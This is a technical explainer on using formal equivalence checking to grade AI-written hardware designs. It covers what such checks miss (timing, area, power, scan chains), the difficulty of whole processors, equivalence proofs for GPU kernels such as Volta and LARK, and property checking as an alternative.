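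Many real jobs start from an existing design. An engineer may want a smaller or faster version of a block, or a translation from another language, and can use the old version as the reference. For a new circuit, the engineer can write a software model first, as FormalRTL did for HiFloat8 arithmetic. The creative work of deciding what the circuit should compute then goes into writing the reference, and the equivalence check doesn't test whether the reference itself is correct.

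Requiring exact equality also penalises correct designs that differ from the reference in ways the specification allows. For example, an arbiter is a circuit that decides which of two units may use a shared memory. If both request it in the same cycle, the specification may allow either to go first. An arbiter that starts with unit A and one that starts with unit B are then both correct, but an equivalence check will find a difference in the first cycle with two requests. The check will also reject a correct design that takes a cycle longer than its reference, unless the grader has allowed for the delay.

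Ghorab and colleagues argue that their check leaves models free to choose their own architecture. A model can choose how the module works internally, such as how it encodes its states, but the outputs must still match the reference on every clock cycle. The model therefore can't use a longer pipeline or finish easy inputs early, and these choices are often the most important ones in a new design.

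### What two equivalent designs can still differ in

An equivalence check compares the values of outputs and nothing else. Engineers need other methods for the rest:

| Quality | How equivalent designs can differ | Usual way to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The slowest path between two registers limits the clock | Static timing analysis |
| Area | One may use many more gates | Synthesis and layout reports |
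| Power | Signals may switch more often | Power analysis |
| Clock-domain crossings | A signal may change just as another clock samples it | Specialised crossing checks |
| Analog behaviour | Voltages may not settle as the digital model assumes | Circuit simulation |
| Readability | Names and structure may be meaningless to people | Review by an engineer |

These differences can decide whether anyone would use the design. Collini and colleagues warn that a plausible module can simulate correctly and still be too slow for its clock. FormalRTL's verified multipliers were slower than engineers' versions. A large netlist would pass an equivalence check against the RTL it came from, but nobody would want to maintain it as source code.

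Engineers also deliberately exclude some circuitry from the comparison. Feng and Abraham describe scan chains, which link a chip's registers so that a machine can test the finished chip. Synthesis adds them to the netlist, but they don't exist in the RTL, so the engineer disables them for the check. A mistake in the disabled circuitry can go unnoticed unless someone simulates the netlist or writes a separate test. Engineers also usually treat analog circuits and blocks bought from another company as black boxes.

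### Whole processors

EQY could split its comparison of two NERV processors into small parts because the processors differed only in their shifter. A processor that a language model writes from scratch has few sections that match the reference.

The two processors may produce the same results at different times, because an instruction set defines what the registers should contain after each instruction but not how many clock cycles the instruction takes. If the reference finishes an addition in one cycle and the candidate has a five-stage pipeline, someone first has to specify which moments in the two designs the tool should compare. The proof must then cover every combination of instructions that can be in the pipeline at once.

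Automatic tools can't do this unaided for large processors, and modern chips are much bigger, with tens to hundreds of billions of transistors according to Zheng and colleagues. The problem barely arises in current benchmarks, since no model in the original RealBench results produced a complete system that passed the testbench.

### Software with the same restrictions

Finiteness alone can't explain hardware's advantage, because a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is finite too. It has about 128 billion bits of state, so a checker could in principle decide whether any two programs on it are equivalent, but there are far too many states for this to be useful in practice. A sceptic could argue that the advantage instead comes from working with small programs of fixed size.

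GPU kernels are good evidence that some software can also be graded against a reference. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, a checker for kernels in which the number of threads, the sizes of the data, every memory address and every branch condition are known in advance. Many efficient kernels already meet these conditions. Volta runs the two kernels being compared on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then decides whether the formulas are equal.

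One test was softmax, which turns a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … into positive shares that add up to 1. The simple version divides each e^(xᵢ) by the sum of them all. An optimised version first subtracts the largest number, M, to avoid huge intermediate values. The results are equal because e^(−M) cancels:

e^(xᵢ − M) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − M) = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Volta proved this from the kernels' assembly code, covering every step in which the optimised version updates M as it reads the list. It took less than three minutes on every benchmark, including matrix multiplication and the attention step of language models. As with hardware, it needed no hand-written invariant.

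Language models can now write such proofs as well. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) described GPU operations in the proof checker Lean, and AI agents then proved kernels equivalent to references written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Of ten kernels sampled from popular open-source systems for running language models, the method verified nine and found a new bug in the tenth, a race condition in which the result could depend on which thread acted first. If similar methods spread, software may lose much of its disadvantage where a good reference exists.

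Both projects treat numbers as exact, however, so they don't check rounding. *LARK* also doesn't guarantee that a kernel stays within its allotted memory. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) identifies AI-written kernels that pass ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers, but give wrong results in floating-point arithmetic. A hardware check covers rounding automatically, because the rounding logic is part of the circuit.

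The sceptic is therefore mostly right that the boundary is between code with fixed sizes, which suits grading against a reference, and code without them. Some software has fixed sizes too, but a grader must first find those programs. Every synthesizable hardware design has fixed sizes by construction, and its interface already defines equality to the bit.

### Smaller proofs and properties

When an equivalence check of a whole hardware design fails to finish, a grader can split it into smaller proofs. Feng and Abraham give the example of a design with two large blocks, blue and green. The engineer compares the two versions of the blue block, then the two versions of the green block, and finally the top level with both blocks treated as black boxes.

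Checking each block separately works only if the candidate has the same blocks, with the same ports, as the reference, so it suits replacing parts of a processor better than designing a new one. Each check may also need assumptions about the block's inputs, which another proof then has to justify.

An AI agent that improves an existing design can also divide the checking over time by comparing the design after each small edit with the previous version. This creates the record of steps that Jiang and Brayton recommend. It helps only if the edits are small, because an agent that rewrites the whole module in one step must again compare two unrelated designs.

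Property checking works in more cases because it doesn't need a reference. An engineer could require that the arbiter never lets both units use the memory at once, and that a unit which keeps requesting access gets its turn within ten cycles. An arbiter can pass whether it favours A or B. Zheng and colleagues describe a framework in which a language model proposes properties for each module of a design, a formal tool proves them separately, and the results combine into a proof about the whole design. They also report that CIll, which uses a language model to suggest missing invariants, verified several RISC-V processors. These proofs cover only the chosen properties, so they don't show that a processor matches a reference in every respect.

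The properties then have to cover everything the reference would have defined. An arbiter that alternates between A and B, even when neither has made a request, satisfies both rules above. Comparing the list with a trusted specification can also be hard. For software, *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) found that a prover could establish full equivalence for only 31.0% of the AI-written specifications that passed every test. Some of the rest may have been right, since proving two specifications equal for all inputs requires induction, which the prover often fails at.
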